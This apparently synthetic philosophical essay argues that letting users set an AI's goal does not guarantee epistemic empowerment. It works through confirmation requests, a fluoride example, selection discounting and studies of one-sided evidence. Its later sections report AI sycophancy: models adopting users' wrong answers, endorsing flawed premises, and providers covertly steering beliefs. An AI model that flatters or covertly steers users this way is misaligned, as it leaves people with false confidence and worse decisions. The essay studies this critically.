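# When Users Ask AI to Confirm Their Beliefs: An Objection to User-Set Goals as the Mark of Epistemic Empowerment

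## The user-directed test and the requests that count against it

Many people now use AI assistants to look things up, weigh arguments and decide what to believe. An assistant can help its user do this better by finding evidence and catching mistakes, or it can push the user toward beliefs that suit somebody else. One simple way to tell the two apart is to ask who chose the AI's goal. The AI strengthens the user's thinking if the user chose the goal, but the user has reason to suspect manipulation if the company behind the AI chose it for its own purposes. The main objection to this test is that users sometimes choose bad goals, in particular by asking AI to agree with them.

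In an invented case, a man who has felt tired for months has come to believe that the fluoride in his town's water is the cause. His sister thinks this is nonsense. He tells an AI assistant that he is certain and that it should prove him right. The assistant replies with six paragraphs on studies of people who drank far more fluoride than he does, a way in which fluoride might affect the thyroid, and reports from people with the same complaint. Every sentence is true, but the reply leaves out the dose in his own tap water and other possible causes such as anaemia and poor sleep. He forwards it to his sister, more certain than he was before.

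Nobody manipulated him in the usual sense. The company that built the assistant has no stake in fluoride. He set the goal and the assistant met it, so if all that counts is who set the goal, the exchange strengthened his thinking. Yet he is no closer to knowing why he is tired, and he may well be slower to see a doctor.

### The test and its appeal

Under the user-directed test, AI is epistemically empowering (it puts a person in a better position to know things) when the user, not the provider, sets its objective. A system fails the test, however accurate it is, if it pursues a provider-directed objective, which is a goal that the company behind the system builds in for its own purposes, such as moving users toward a belief. Any system that pursues the user's objective passes, whatever that objective is. The objection is only to this last claim, and the fluoride case does not suggest that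 companies should be allowed to steer people.

Suppose now that a company selling water filters runs the assistant and has trained it to raise worries about tap water. The man asks an open question, whether fluoride could be making him tired, and gets the same six paragraphs, word for word. Under the user-directed test, the filter company's assistant fails and the obedient one passes. Treating them differently is partly right, since the filter company would have given him those paragraphs whatever he had wanted to find out. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that similar interventions can differ morally depending on whose interests they serve, what the user understands, and whether they preserve autonomous choice. The user-directed test considers only the first of these, and it substitutes the user's instructions for his interests. The man told the obedient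 assistant to prove him right, but his interest was in getting well.

This narrowing lets people apply the test without deciding which beliefs are true. Other standards require that decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to disempower users. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are misaligned with their values. Applying the part about beliefs requires knowing what is true. That is often easy when a user thinks that strangers are conspiring against him. But in a dispute over rent control, whoever applies the standard takes a side, and if that person works for an AI company, the company ends up deciding what its users ought to believe.

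An auditor who uses the user-directed test can examine the system's instructions and training without taking a position on rent control. The test also rules out all covert steering, including steering toward true beliefs. OpenAI's rule that its models must not pursue an agenda of their own has a similar appeal.

Users would struggle to apply the user-directed test. In the *AI and My Values* (2026) study, participants who could see an AI's reasoning still could not assess whether its explanations served their interests or hidden objectives (there were none in the study). *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an agent had more influence when it tailored its case to what it knew of a person's situation, though it offered no new evidence and people did not think it more trustworthy or competent. That paper recommends that agents which help with decisions show what outcome they are advocating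 and whose objective it serves. Users could then apply the test themselves.

### Where the idea comes from

This version of the test is a reconstruction. It condenses a worry that recurs in recent work on "AI for epistemics", efforts to build AI that helps people find out what is true. The writers who raise this worry mostly judge AI by another standard.

Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, feared that once AI becomes much better than people at persuasion, beliefs might depend less on what is true and more on what the controllers of AI systems want people to believe. This worry is the case against provider-directed objectives and the reason for the user-directed test. But the same list of dangers includes a counterexample to the test, a danger that no provider causes. Finnveden worried about users who have an assistant shield them from arguments for positions they consider reprehensible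 today, even though some of those positions could turn out to be right. Such users might never be able to change their minds again.

A longer essay by the same author, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), proposes checks on the provider. Evaluators could look for models that become evasive or rely on different sources where the developer has commercial interests, and a law could forbid anyone to pay another company to make its AI favour them. The essay's standard, however, is truth. It compares how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything, and suggests testing whether people answer questions better or worse after talking to the AI. The assistant used by the man with the fluoride theory would do badly by that standard, whether it was following his instructions or someone else's.

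In 2026 Forethought, a research group, returned to the theme in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which describes an actor who builds a supposedly neutral aid to thinking and shapes it to further an agenda. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* points out that a company might also bias a system without realising it, by training it on something like its own profits. Both essays, like Forethought's sketches of decision-support tools, aim for AI that tracks the truth. The second also raises the concern that people may withdraw into bubbles where AI filters everything they read.

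The idea closest to the user-directed test comes from a debate about market power. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) contrast "platform agents", which dominant technology companies control and which act for those companies, with "agent advocates", which users control and which act exclusively in users' interests. They are concerned about surveillance, lock-in and platforms' power over attention. They answer the objections that platform agents are harmless, that advocates are not feasible, and that advocates would not solve problems such as fraud. They do not discuss users who want an advocate to back a mistaken belief. They come closest when they say that letting users decide what to attend to could have "some negative implications", which they accept for the sake of shifting power away from platforms.

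Older and broader treatments consider the provider's motives alongside other factors. *CCC/Code 8.7* (2021), on the use of AI against modern slavery, calls manipulation undesirable when it puts the user in more danger, or when it brings maximal benefits to the party providing the AI at the user's expense. According to Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, whether an influence is permissible depends on context, including what developers know that users do not and who gains from the result. All of this work treats a provider's hidden objective as a warning sign. The user-directed test treats the absence of a hidden objective, together with an instruction from the user, as enough to show that nothing is wrong. The objection therefore applies to anyone who assumes that a user who is in control is thinking better, but it does not refute Finnveden or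 Forethought.

### A test of manner

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, starts from how an influence works and argues that neither covertness nor getting past a person's scrutiny reliably identifies manipulation. This contrasts with a common view, adopted in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), that manipulation often operates covertly, by hiding the influencer's intentions or using emotional and cognitive weak points to get past scrutiny. For example, house buyers may know that an estate agent is using the smell of fresh cookies to lure them and still be manipulated. Ordinary testimony isn't manipulation, even though people often accept a credible speaker's word without deliberating. Manipulation doesn't require an intention to trick either. A website owner who lets software test page designs and keep the one that sells most may end up with a manipulative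 page without having meant to deceive anyone.

Klenk proposes the indifference criterion instead. An influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the influencer, whether a person or a system, did not choose its means in order to reveal reasons to the person influenced. The filter company's assistant clearly meets this criterion, because it raises worries to sell filters. The assistant that obeyed the order to prove the man right is harder to classify. It gave him reasons, but it selected them, and left out a paragraph on anaemia, to support the conclusion he had ordered. Klenk's criterion therefore arguably counts as manipulative an exchange that passes the user-directed test, though it is odd to say that a tool manipulated a man by doing exactly what he told it to.

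Even if one disagrees with that verdict, the comparison weakens the case for the user-directed test. The test's great appeal was that it doesn't require deciding which beliefs are true, but Klenk's criterion doesn't require that either. Klenk's criterion does require an explanation of why a system produced one output and not another, which is hard to get.

### Why people ask to be proved right

Motivated reasoning is reasoning driven by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than to be accurate. A person can have both wishes at once. The man may badly want both to know what is wrong with him and to win the argument with his sister.

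In the psychologist Ziva Kunda's classic 1990 account, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) summarises it, people typically reach a desired conclusion, and hold on to it, only when they can justify it to themselves with reasons that look objective. The literature calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) reads Kunda as saying that people do this partly by searching their memory for beliefs that are likely to support the conclusion they want.

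If Kunda is right, the need for a justification limits what people can come to believe, because some conclusions are too implausible for a person to justify unaided. AI could weaken that limit. A man who searches his own memory for evidence against fluoride will soon run out, but with an assistant he can search much of what has been written on the subject and get the results in the tone of a reference work. *How AI can fuel confirmation bias* suggests that a confident tone, personalisation and ease of use might make AI especially effective at producing elaborate justifications for what people already believe or wish to believe.

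Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence that fits what one already thinks. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) classes it as a type of motivated reasoning and cites an experiment in which people choosing political material online spent longer on content that matched their views, regardless of the source's quality. But some confirmation bias is not clearly motivated. In Peter Wason's experiments of the 1960s, people looked for confirmation of their hypotheses about number sequences, though they had no obvious stake in them beyond having thought of them. Someone can therefore ask an AI for supporting evidence out of habit, without strongly wanting a particular answer.

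The corresponding fault in an AI is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, whether or not the user asked for it. Sharma and colleagues note that training on human feedback can encourage it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) calls it confirmation bias toward what the user wants, and borrows an argument from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that such bias is useful in a group, where everyone argues their own side and others challenge the weak points. The assistant did not challenge the weak points in the man's argument, as his sister might have.

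The user-directed test easily handles sycophancy that users did not request. If a company trains its model to please users so that they come back, the flattery serves a provider-directed objective and the system fails the test. Requests for agreement are the hard case. Users do seem to enjoy agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received thumbs-up ratings at a rate above the baseline, although the severe kinds made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users give a thumbs-up after the answer, so the rating cannot show that they had asked for agreement.

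### Three requests that pass

A confirmation request is an instruction to an AI to support something the user already believes. The fluoride prompt is one example, and another is "I'm sure our landlord overcharges us for heating. Tell me why I'm right."

A one-sided brief is a case for one conclusion, written at the user's request, that leaves out or plays down the case against it. For example, a user might ask, "Write the strongest argument for buying the flat on Mill Road, and skip the downsides." The user need not believe the conclusion yet, and may want the text for someone else, as a debater or a lawyer does. Many such requests are harmless, and a test that failed them all would be strange. The objection requires only that some users, such as a person deciding whether to buy the flat, read the brief to make up their own minds.

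An avoidance request asks an AI to keep evidence against a belief out of the user's sight. For example, a user might say, "When you summarise the news for me each morning, leave out anything critical of the party I vote for." Finnveden's user who wants shelter from reprehensible views is making the same kind of request. An avoidance request can be a standing instruction, so the filter may still be running long after the user has stopped thinking about it.

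The requests from the tenant, the flat buyer and the party loyalist all pass the user-directed test, because each user chose the objective and the AI pursues it as instructed. No company gains from the conclusion, and the steering is not covert, since the person who benefits or suffers from the slant asked for it.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), considers a similar case, in which a user wants to explore the flat-earth theory. An agent that strictly follows the user's preference might give a thorough and non-judgmental tour of the theory, at the risk of lending it legitimacy. The paper tentatively proposes that the agent refuse some requests, such as those for incitement to violence, and otherwise add context but leave control with the user by default. It also observes that one person's goals for their own knowledge can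 conflict. The wish to satisfy curiosity quickly can undermine the wish to understand, and an AI that serves only the first wish may reinforce false beliefs. If so, "the user's objective" may refer to more than one goal, and a defender of the test can use that ambiguity.

### The argument in steps

The objection runs as follows.

1. According to the user-directed test, an AI is epistemically empowering whenever the user, and not the provider, sets the objective it pursues.
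2. When a user makes a confirmation request, orders a one-sided brief or makes an avoidance request, the user sets the objective.
3. In some of these cases the AI, by doing what the user asked, leaves the user surer of a belief than they would otherwise have been, with no better grounds for it.
4. An AI that does this to a user does not epistemically empower that user.
5. So the user-directed test is too permissive: some AI that passes it does not empower.

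Premise 1 only restates the test. Each of the other premises has an opponent.

The reply from reflective aims is that premise 2 is false. Reflective aims are those a person would endorse after calm, informed consideration, as opposed to what they ask for in the moment. On this reply, the man's objective was to stop being tired, not to hear that fluoride is to blame, so an assistant that took his prompt literally was not pursuing his objective.

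One reply to Premise 3 is that one-sided advocacy can still aid inquiry. A reader who knows that a brief is one-sided can allow for it, and may learn the best arguments for a position faster than from a balanced survey. This reply fits the one-sided brief much better than the avoidance request, which may give the user nothing to read.

The third reply is that epistemic paternalism, interfering with a person's inquiry without their consent in order to improve their beliefs, is worse than the mistakes it prevents. The strong form of this reply denies premise 4, holding that to empower people is to leave them in charge of their own inquiries, including the ones they conduct badly. A weaker form accepts the whole argument but denies that anyone should act on it by building AI that overrules its users.

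Premise 3 also needs its own defense. The objector's bolder claim is that a goal like the man's is epistemically self-defeating, because meeting it undermines the justification he wanted from it. But everything he read about fluoride was true, and true statements that bear on a question usually count as evidence. The objector needs an argument to show that the man could read six paragraphs of them and have no better grounds than before.

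## Why evidence gathered to order proves little

Getting exactly what you asked for can defeat your purpose in asking. The objector thinks this happened to the man with the fluoride theory. To support this claim, the objector has to say what the man wanted from the assistant's six paragraphs and explain how true statements could fail to provide it.

### What a self-defeating goal is

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known account of self-defeat in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though he was writing about theories of how to act, not requests. He called a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives them will, on the whole, achieve them less well. His main example is the theory that each person's rational aim is for their own life to go as well as possible. A driver's car might break down in the desert at midnight. He never does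 anything he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. He offers the only passing motorist a large reward, payable at his home, but the motorist can tell he won't pay once he is safe, and drives on. By his own standard, the driver would have been better off as someone who keeps promises.

Parfit judges each theory by the aims it sets, and a critic of the user-directed test can use the same method by showing that the man's request failed by his own standards. This criticism preserves the test's neutrality about which beliefs are true, which the critic would give up by complaining that the man should care more about truth.

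But Parfit also set aside cases of incompetence. If a thief steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, and keeps getting caught, the fault is in him and not in the theory that he should look after himself. This exclusion is a problem for the objector, because a defender of the test can likewise say that nothing was wrong with the paragraphs and that the man with the fluoride theory misread them.

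The harm in the fluoride case comes from the AI doing what the man asked, whereas the harm in the desert case comes from the driver's disposition. The fluoride case is therefore closer to direct self-defeat, which Adams (1989), summarising Parfit in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, describes as resulting from actually doing what a theory recommends. An epistemically self-defeating goal, then, is one whose fulfilment undermines the knowledge or justification that the person wanted from it.

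This definition leaves out much of what people want from an AI. The man may have wanted to know why he was tired. He may have wanted justification, meaning grounds that would entitle him to his confidence even if he turned out to be wrong. But he may only have wanted comfort, or points to use in the argument with his sister. If he wanted points to use, the assistant served him well and nothing was defeated. Comfort can fail, for instance if he remembers that he asked for the paragraphs and they stop reassuring him, but he would then lose a feeling rather than a reason for his belief.

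In practice, wanting comfort is hard to separate from wanting grounds. If Kunda was right about the need for a justification, many people who want comfort from an AI also want grounds, or at least something they can mistake for grounds.

### Five studies out of twenty

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that a person would be more likely to get it if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. With $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence:

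$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was, however interesting the evidence may be to read.

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. Researchers have run twenty independent studies of it, and each study supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A user tells an AI to find five studies that support the claim, and the AI reads all twenty and returns five that do.

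A reader who treats these as five studies drawn at random will give each a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Together the five give a ratio of about 16, which raises belief to 94%. But the AI picked studies that supported the claim, and it would have found five whenever at least five of the twenty did. That is almost certain if the claim is true, and it still happens about 95% of the time if the claim is false, since a false claim will have eight studies in its favour on average. The ratio is therefore about 1.05, and belief should rise only to about 51%.

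| What the AI reports | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five studies drawn at random, all in favour | 0.168 | 0.010 | 16.4 | 94% |
| Five studies in favour, picked from twenty | over 0.999 | 0.949 | 1.05 | 51% |
| The full count: 14 of 20 in favour | 0.192 | 0.005 | 39.5 | 98% |
| The full count: 8 of 20 in favour | 0.004 | 0.180 | 0.02 | 2% |

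The last two rows show what the user gave up. The AI had already read enough to nearly settle the question, one way or the other, but the instruction kept most of that evidence out of the answer.

How much five supporting studies should change a user's belief also depends on how many studies the AI looked through. If only six studies existed, finding five in favour should bring belief to 91%. If there were ten, it should bring belief to 72%. When a friend finds five supporting studies in an afternoon at the library, that is some evidence for the claim, because he might well have found fewer if the claim were false. An assistant that can search most of what people have written on a subject will rarely find fewer than five, even if the claim is false. Unless the assistant reports how many studies it passed over, even a careful user has to guess how much to discount the ones it found.

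So the man could read six paragraphs of true statements and have hardly better grounds for his belief than before. True statements normally count as evidence because which ones people come across depends on whether the belief is true. Here, the man's instruction almost guaranteed that he would receive support for his belief either way. Giving evidence less weight because we know somebody picked it to support a conclusion is called selection discounting.

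The reader who became 94% confident may be right. But if the claim had been false, he would still have received five supporting studies about nineteen times in twenty and been just as sure, so it's hard to call his belief knowledge.

### Nobody can plan to be convinced

The discounting reader's one-point gain comes with a risk attached. Averaged over the two possibilities, the AI has about a 2.5% chance of failing to find five supporting studies. Since even a false claim normally has that many, a failure would be devastating, and belief should drop from 50% to about 0.01%. The reader therefore faces a 97.5% chance of gaining 1.3 percentage points and a 2.5% chance of losing nearly 50. The two cancel out exactly, and they do so in every such case, because of an identity in probability theory:

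$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\neg E)\,P(H\mid \neg E)$$

The left side is the person's current belief. The right side is the average of the beliefs they might end up with, each weighted by how likely it is. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A rational person who expected a search to raise their confidence would already have the higher confidence.

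Yudkowsky's example comes from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of many accused women, noticed that accusers took it as proof of guilt when a woman fled. If she stayed, they said the devil had kept her there. An accuser who counts both outcomes as evidence of guilt learns nothing from which one happens.

The reader who ignores how the studies were selected is in a similar position to those accusers. Five supporting studies raise his confidence to 94%, but four would have raised it to 90% and one to 64%. Nothing the AI could find under his instruction would lower it, so he can know before he asks that he will almost certainly become more confident.

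### The case for reading it anyway

A theorem seems to favour the man's request. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. The proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, compares two plans. Someone who decides now must choose a single act, the one with the highest expected utility (the average value of its results, weighted by their probabilities). Someone who looks first can choose a different act for each thing they might find. With $A_j$ for the acts and $E_k$ for the possible findings:

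$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j\mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j\mid E_k)$$

The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of deciding now. A person who looks can still do what they would have done anyway, so they lose nothing by looking, and they gain if some possible finding would lead them to a better act. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. She was addressing why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less can be correctly calculated from the evidence it includes.

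The proof doesn't require the evidence to be balanced. Suppose the user with the twenty studies has to bet on whether the claim is true. If he bets without asking the AI, he will be right half the time. If he asks for five supporting studies and discounts them properly, he will bet on the claim when the AI finds five and against it when it doesn't, and he will be right about 52.5% of the time. For a user like this, the one-sided request isn't harmful, but it is a poor choice, because he could have asked for the full count just as easily and been right about 92% of the time.

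Good's theorem has conditions, however. Getting the evidence must have no downside the person cares about, including dread, so it can be reasonable not to want to know. The person must also update their beliefs correctly and then act on them. The reader who ignores selection does not update correctly, and this can cost him money. Suppose he is offered a bet that pays €1 if the claim is true and loses €3 if it is false. At 50% confidence he would rightly refuse. Once the AI has raised his confidence to 94%, he accepts. Because he ends up accepting almost regardless of whether the claim is true, he loses about €1 on average, whereas he would have lost nothing if he hadn't asked.

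Philosophers also dispute how far the theorem applies even to people who reason well, though the man's problem is more ordinary than the ones they raise. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem's conclusion is false as usually stated and that its proof relies on substantial assumptions. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not hold for people whose degrees of belief are imprecise, given the plausible theories of how such people should decide.

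### Fishing for compliments

This suggests that a clear-headed person cannot rig an inquiry in their own favour. The philosopher Bernhard Salow defends that conclusion in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018). He imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. It seems he could achieve this by talking mostly to people who probably think well of him and avoiding the harsh comments online. Parfit had similarly suggested in a later book that a person trying to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

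Salow replies that knowing about the bias cancels its effect on the evidence. He compares the reader to a juror who has just heard the prosecution and knew beforehand that the prosecutor would present only what looked bad for the defendant. If the case is no stronger than expected, the juror has no reason yet to lean towards guilt. Similarly, someone who picks up a creationist book expects it to contain facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory, and should already have allowed for them. If the facts are less awkward than expected, the book should make the reader more confident of evolution.

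A well-informed and loyal friend can't help either. If you asked him to tell you only if you are popular, you would learn from his silence that you are not.

Salow's claim is narrow because he counts an inquiry as biased only if the person can expect the evidence to favour one side, given everything they know, including how they set the inquiry up. He agrees that people can bias their beliefs in other ways. Someone who knows their own weaknesses might print the case for a claim in a handsome font and the case against it in Comic Sans, or ask a friend to tell them in a year's time that they are popular, expecting to have forgotten the arrangement by then. Salow sets such tricks aside because they rely on irrationality or lost information. In a footnote he adds that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, so one-sided reading may be quite effective at producing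 the beliefs they want.

For users of AI, the exceptions matter more than the rule. Suppose a user tells an assistant with a long memory to back up his views on diet, then reads its answers eight months later. The assistant may still be following that instruction, so he has tricked himself, perhaps without meaning to.

A person who cares only about passing some threshold, such as 90% likely, has one more option, which Salow credits to the philosopher Thomas Kelly. They can keep inquiring until the evidence makes the belief at least that likely, and then stop. Their motive is suspect, but the inquiry is unbiased and often fails to reach the threshold. If the belief starts at 50%, the chance of ever reaching 90% is at most five in nine, since any higher chance would push the average final probability above 50%.

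Salow connects his conclusion to a disputed principle, that people's evidence always settles what is and is not part of it. If the principle is false, he argues, people could rig their inquiries after all. He finds that absurd and so accepts the principle. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, takes the possibility seriously. In Das's example, someone is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is a white wall under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary wood smeared with perfume. Das assumes that looking at a red wall proves that it is red, that smelling sandalwood proves that it is sandalwood, and that a person cannot tell when either sense has been fooled. Whichever possibility is true, the person's evidence then rules out at least one of the two fakes and never rules out the real thing, so their confidence that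 the wall is red sandalwood rises to about 99.5% or higher.

If Das is right, Good's theorem has exceptions even for people who update their beliefs in the standard way. But these exceptions are little help to someone who makes a confirmation request. The wall example depends on illusions the person cannot detect, whereas the man with the fluoride theory knew what he had told the assistant to do.

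### Whether people discount

In theory, selection discounting removes the harm. A reader who discounts properly ends up 51% confident, bets sensibly and loses only the chance to have asked a better question. But experiments show that many people discount too little, even when the experimenters make the selection obvious.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes, adapted from real cases. In one, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Some students read only the background, some also read one side's arguments, and some read both sides. All then estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff (the prosecution in the criminal cases and the mother in the custody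 cases).

The experimenters made it easy to discount one-sided arguments. They repeatedly told the students who read only one side that the jurors had seen both. The arguments added no facts to the background, so a student could have worked out much of the missing case. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's side estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's side and 11.3 among those who read both.

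The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Those who had seen one side gave slightly narrower ranges (10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1). Their estimates were no more accurate, and the estimates of those who had seen only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. One side's evidence alone makes a coherent story, and the students seem to have taken that coherence as a reason for confidence.

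The gap of about three votes in 20 is modest, but it grew when the advocacy improved. In another experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors arguing two of the cases for nearly four minutes a side. Those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer estimated 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 7.7 among those who saw only the defendant's lawyer. In the first experiment, the bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is when a reader most needs to hear the other side.

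Brenner and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on 149 students, all of whom saw one side of each case. Before estimating the vote, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. That question cut the gap between the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students who answered it rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so they did not have a low opinion of the other side. Without the question, they apparently would not have thought much about that side.

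The experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) comes closer to a confirmation request. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them the remaining numbers that fitted this guess, adding others only if fewer than three did. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. More accurate estimates earned more money.

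In one round the first number was 150, so most people guessed high. The source then showed them 110, 150 and 110 and held back two numbers. Anything it held back had to be below 100, so participants could count each missing number as 70, the average of the three low numbers, and get an overall average of 110. Averaging only the numbers they had seen gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the screen made the same information visible by showing a 70 for each missing number, and the median answer was 110.

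Enke scored each answer on a scale from 0, if the participant fully allowed for the missing numbers, to 1, if they ignored them. The 74 people who saw selected numbers scored on average between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. But among participants who used a consistent method (about half of them), 87% made either the full correction or none at all, and a fair number made the full one.

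Several variations of the experiment help explain the failure. Six practice rounds with feedback made no difference. People also ignored the missing numbers when the computer withheld them at random, so the difficulty wasn't just reasoning about a slanted source. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, people neglected the missing ones more, even though these were as easy to work out as before. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half. Like the students in the legal experiment, many participants could have made the correction but didn't think of it. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results.

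The effect of computational difficulty is a bad sign for AI answers, which can give a reader a great deal to process. But neither the students nor Enke's participants had asked for slanted evidence, and they had no reason to hope for one answer over another. A user who has just asked for it has, in effect, been given the reminder. That user also wants the conclusion, which may make them less willing to use the reminder. Experiments with agreeable chatbots are more direct evidence on whether the reminder or the desire matters more.

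### When a request defeats itself

The objector can use these results to answer the charge of incompetence. Parfit could set the bungling thief aside because he was assessing a theory, and people's failures to follow a theory need not count against it. The user-directed test is supposed to pick out AI that puts people in a better position to know things, and whether AI does that depends on how people respond to what they read. Enke's participants understood the rule and had money at stake, yet many still ignored the missing numbers. A standard for AI can't dismiss such a common mistake as the fault of individual users.

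Still, a request is self-defeating only if the user wants knowledge or justification from the answer, as the person deciding about the flat on Mill Road does and a debater does not.

The answer must also be one the user would have received in much the same form if the belief had been false. Whether it is depends on the subject as well as the wording of the request. Suppose the tenant who is sure the landlord overcharges for heating gives the AI two years of bills and the published tariff. If the landlord has charged correctly, an honest assistant will struggle to find anything to report, so an overcharge it finds in the bills is good evidence, even though the tenant asked to be told they were right. The fluoride literature is far larger and more mixed, and an assistant could fill six paragraphs from it whether or not the user's belief was true.

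Finally, the user is misled only if they give the answer more weight than they should, given how its evidence was selected. If they discount it fully, they have wasted a question but have not been misled. A brief may even teach them something when its arguments are better than they expected, and models of competing advocates build on this. With avoidance requests, the mistake is to give too much weight to what the answer leaves out, as when the party loyalist takes the lack of criticism in a morning summary as a sign that there was nothing to criticise.

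The man with the fluoride theory meets all three conditions if he wanted, at least in part, to find out why he was tired. But asking to be proved right is not self-defeating in itself. The same request can produce good evidence when it concerns a short stack of bills, and a reader who remembers what they asked for can read the result without harm.

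## Asking AI to confirm a belief

A user who remembers asking for a one-sided answer can allow for its slant. But few people stop at one answer, and they bring whatever confidence they gained from it to their next question. When the man who blames fluoride asks the assistant something else, he will do so believing that studies support him.

### How a belief comes back stronger

The process starts when the user puts the belief in the prompt. The man could have asked what makes people tired for months, which would have left the assistant free to mention anaemia, but he wrote that fluoride was the cause. This matters even when a user doesn't demand agreement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", will probably get an affirming reply, and so will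 someone who asks whether films are getting shorter.

The model then selects and words its answer to fit the user's belief. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six older models by asking each question neutrally and then again with a hint that the user favoured another answer. On factual questions that the small model Qwen-2.5-7B had got right, it switched to the user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. Reasoning reduced switching in most of the models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six switched more often on questions with no single correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, where their reasoning tended to skip the trade-offs. The slanted reasoning looked much like ordinary reasoning in length, vocabulary and tone, so a reader could hardly spot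 it from the prose.

Models resist plain falsehoods better. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept insisting on something false. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the false claim. The fluoride theory is harder for an assistant to resist than the claim that a square has five sides, because the assistant can support the theory without writing a false sentence.

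Next, the user takes the answer as independent support. The man feels that someone else has looked into the matter and agrees with him, even though much of the agreement came from his own prompt. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants often called chatbots that echoed their views "objective", "fair" or "honest".

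His next prompt then starts from a firmer belief. He may ask which filter removes the most fluoride, or why his doctor never mentioned it. In both questions he assumes that fluoride is making him tired, and the AI can answer either one helpfully without examining that assumption. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call this "premise endorsement", accepting a flawed assumption and building on it. It is easy to miss because the AI never says "you're right".

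### Learning nothing and becoming sure

Batista and Griffiths built a mathematical model of this loop. Their user is a perfect Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as the odds formula requires. She starts with some evidence, $d_0$, and tells a chatbot one hypothesis, $h^*$, which she picks at random in proportion to how likely she thinks each hypothesis is. An impartial chatbot would answer with a new example from the real world, and enough of these would lead her to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot answers with an example, $d_1$, of the kind she would see if $h^*$ were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats $d_1$ as evidence about the real world.

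The average belief in any hypothesis $h$ after one such exchange is:

$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)\;=\;p(h\mid d_0)$$

The fraction is her new belief after seeing $d_1$. The sum to its right is the probability that the chatbot sends her $d_1$. That sum equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel and leave the belief she started with. The average belief across many users therefore doesn't change.

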